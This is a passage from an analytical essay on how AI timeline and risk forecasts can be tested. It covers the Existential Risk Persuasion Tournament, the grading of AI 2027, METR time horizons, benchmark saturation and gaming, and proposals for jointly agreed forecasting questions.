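The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and 3.0 / 0.081 ≈ 37. Starting from even odds, she needs about 37 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1, or more if she is unlucky.

Those questions also have to be independent. Questions about AI benchmarks seldom are, because a model that does unexpectedly well on one usually does so on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OSWorld, a test of computer use, correlate with scores on benchmarks of coding and AI research. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of ρ, a rough formula for how many independent questions they are worth is

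n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Thirty-seven questions with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between them provide about as much evidence as two independent questions. Adding more benchmarks would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two.

### First results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the institute's figures for the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

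| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the columns. But much the same advances in language models produced all four. If they are effectively one result, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

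Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts who expect rapid progress in their own field would do well on the AI questions and badly on the climate ones, so the AI results are only modest evidence that AI experts understand their subject better than superforecasters do.

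Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple programs, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such programs predict well. A fast takeoff would break the trend, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a forecaster could predict one.

The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, but this does not rule out a modest connection. Each person's accuracy score is based on at most 38 questions, some of them closely related, so it partly reflects luck, which would make any connection harder to detect.

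A 2026 result from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel puts superforecasters ahead of experts and the public. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one AI system now ranks above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often call for judgement about one-off events. If the result holds up, all three groups expected it too late and the superforecasters were the least wrong, though "likely parity" may not count as beating the standard.

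### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the pace of progress on each prediction with the scenario's schedule. Overall, progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%.

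The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group prefers averaging by category because its main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power will achieve. That is a sensible reason, but counting every prediction equally is also defensible.

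It can even be unclear what a forecast predicted. METR's time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the group originally showed readers, which contained an error.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used about 75% in its forecasts. The group had removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. Dropping them makes sense for judging where AI stands now, but it makes the new estimate hard to compare with the earlier one. The August review also found a clear miss. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects and prioritizes computing power in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign that this had happened.

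At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Both dates assume that progress continues at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. The grades cover only the period before the predicted takeoff, when fast and slow takeoffs can look nearly identical, as in the toy model. The AI Futures Project itself doubts that evidence available at the end of 2026 will show with high confidence whether a takeoff will begin in 2027. The grades are even less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, because the scenario's two endings share the same account of 2025 and 2026.

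### Where the yardsticks run out

Forecasters on several sides use METR's time horizon, so it is the closest thing they have to a shared measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR calculates the 50% horizon by timing skilled people on each task, fitting a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from how long the task takes people, and finding the task length at which that chance is 50%. The method therefore needs many tasks longer than the horizon it measures.

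Few tasks are long enough to test the best systems. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 take people eight hours or more. None takes over 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. If an AI completed about half of the 31 longest tasks, and they were treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 32% to 68%.

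METR's published time horizon ranges often run from half to double the central estimate. The choice of curve shape adds to the uncertainty, since reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), the author did not know whether one Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Errors of this size are larger than some of the disagreements that the measure is supposed to settle. For example, two predictions that start from the same point and use Kokotajlo's and Lifland's doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months would take three years to differ by a factor of two. The two forecasters disagreed more about whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year or 125 working years. Even one working year is 125 times the 16-hour limit, so METR's present tasks cannot measure horizons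 in the range where that disagreement matters.

The measure also covers a narrow kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but those in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, an AI with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes in visual computer use. An economist who expects AI to spread slowly through office work may therefore see little reason to revise her forecast when the software horizon doubles.

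A post on the forum LessWrong, *How to game the METR plot*, adds that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics are public, so a laboratory could train its models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to cheat. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier data and on similar trends in other datasets. The reply defends the long-run trend well, but earlier data doesn't make the newest measurements more precise, and forecasters who disagree about acceleration care most about those.

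Other benchmarks stop being useful sooner. Test questions leak into training data, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A score of 95% may fit both a forecast of steady progress and a forecast of explosive progress, because the scale has no room left to show the difference.

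Outsiders have to rely on laboratories' own reports to judge how much AI speeds up AI research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's grading post pointed out that individual answers in one survey of Anthropic's staff ranged from a 30% speed-up to 700%. The project was in effect grading one uncertain estimate against another, and lowering its own estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had put *AI 2027* further behind schedule.

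### Wording, influence and rarity

A question can resolve without testing the beliefs behind people's forecasts. One of the tournament's questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 might still give a low probability, because Bostrom may use a stricter definition or say nothing.

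The survey that Epoch AI analysed, which the newsletter AI Digest ran to collect forecasts for the end of 2025, met several problems of this kind:

- OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it rates, so a question about that rating had no answer.
- The organisers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July, which made scores before and after hard to compare.
- Forecasters on FrontierMath saw a starting score from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores, decided the result.
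- The final score on RE-Bench came from five of its seven tasks.

Authors can also decide afterwards that they chose the wrong measure. The biggest error in *AI 2027*'s quantitative predictions was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, as measured by a survey. In August its authors wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but they would have had little reason to question the survey if it had matched their prediction.

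When a prediction is vague, critics have to make it precise themselves. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes a precise version of Anthropic's prediction and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all but calls for intermediate predictions too. If powerful AI has not arrived by the deadline, Anthropic could still object that it never accepted the critic's definition.

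A published forecast may also change what it predicts. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and the chance that they act is twice the risk that a trusted forecaster publishes. If she publishes 30%, they have a 60% chance of acting, and the risk falls to 18%. The only figure that remains correct after publication is the solution of

p = 0.3 − 0.2 × 2p

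which is about 21%. If no catastrophe follows, critics can say that she exaggerated, and she can say that governments listened.

Forecasts of rapid progress could have the opposite effect by attracting investment. Attention also changes what laboratories do with a benchmark. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies work hard to improve the scores they announce. Others expected companies to avoid reporting results on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, because a high score would invite scrutiny.

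One solution is to assume in forecasts that nobody intervenes. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. This separates judgements about technology from judgements about politics, but if a government slows development, AI capabilities that arrive later than predicted will no longer count against the forecast.

Disputes about rare catastrophes are the hardest to settle. Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, while the AI experts gave it 0.35%. If it doesn't happen, the result favours the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1 (0.9999 / 0.9965). It would take about 880 such periods without a catastrophe, roughly 7,000 years, to favour them by 20 to 1. A catastrophe by 2030 would favour the experts by 35 to 1.

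Nuclear engineers also study accidents that are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting them. A 1975 American reactor safety study, which Jackson and colleagues describe, broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. Engineers can collect data on pumps and valves before any meltdown happens. But the method works only if they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI systems used in open-ended settings.

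### Whether near-term events separate the camps

People who think the dispute can be settled reply that the camps should make different predictions about events leading up to a takeoff, so those events will show who is right well before 2100. The AI Digest survey, which collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of 2025, offers a partial test.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
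|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

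OpenAI released its o3 model while the survey was running, so some respondents saw higher starting scores. The revenue figure was also several months old, though Epoch AI thinks a newer one would have closed only part of the gap.

People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The first group's mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

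The test included few sceptics, the people whose disagreement matters most. Nine-tenths of the respondents expected such machines by 2040, and three-quarters gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Epoch AI also notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ mainly over how informative benchmarks are about progress towards human-level AI. As the discussion of linking assumptions showed, forecasters like these can agree on every score and still interpret the same result differently.

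The overlaps described earlier, in the 2022 tournament's short-run forecasts and between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, are further evidence that the reply is too optimistic about ordinary progress measures.

The few near-term questions on which the camps are far apart would provide stronger evidence. In the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave a median 25% chance that an evaluator would find dangerous autonomous abilities by 2030, and the sceptics gave 1%. A yes would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, more than the 37 questions at the start of this section would be expected to provide, but a no would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1 (0.99 / 0.75). It would take about five independent questions that divided the groups this sharply to reach 20 to 1 if the concerned group were right, and about 12 if the sceptics were.

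A yes would still show only that the concerned group had better predicted what AI can do, not that it was right about whether AI would use those abilities to take power. The limit on cruxes also applies, since an event that sceptics already consider likely cannot raise their estimate of catastrophe very much.

### Collecting data that both sides accept

Held-out tests, whose tasks the evaluators keep secret, would make benchmark results harder to game. Sarma and colleagues suggest tests with new questions every month, tests that a program generates at the moment of use, and private test sets with strict access rules, all run outside the leading laboratories. About 85% of METR's tasks are already private. However, a sceptic who thinks the tasks are too tidy cannot inspect the secret ones. A small panel from both camps could examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

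Longer tasks are also expensive. Timing three skilled people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take 90 person-months of work before any AI was tested. By the time that work was finished, testing the best systems might require even longer tasks.

Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to use a standard format to record how much of their own research is automated. A laboratory has little reason to publish such figures alone, because competitors could learn from them and regulators might react, so the researchers suggest an industry agreement or information-sharing arranged by governments. For the figures to be useful in a dispute, laboratories would need to ask the same questions and sample staff the same way every time. They would also need to run some timed trials, because the METR trial of early-2025 tools showed that programmers' impressions can be very wrong. Sarma and colleagues also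 propose that forecasters with long timelines reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, which only the laboratories' records could show.

They add that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. More frequent measurement would give earlier warning, but monthly readings of the same trend are not independent tests.

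Registering questions beforehand would reduce arguments about what the results mean. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Readers can see the grader's standards, but one person chose them, and neither Aschenbrenner nor his critics had to agree to them.

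A joint list would need more negotiation. Both sides would write the questions, give probabilities, name a referee and decide what to do if a company drops a category or a benchmark changes its tasks. Instead of adding five more coding tests, they would do better to spread the questions over subjects that are unlikely to all surprise forecasters at once, such as factory construction, company hiring and laboratory results. They should also score a simple trend forecast alongside their own, since the tournament's individual forecasters could not beat one. They would also have to agree on what happens to each question if governments slow AI down, because a forecaster who assumed no slowdown would want to cancel the question, while one who predicted the slowdown would want credit.
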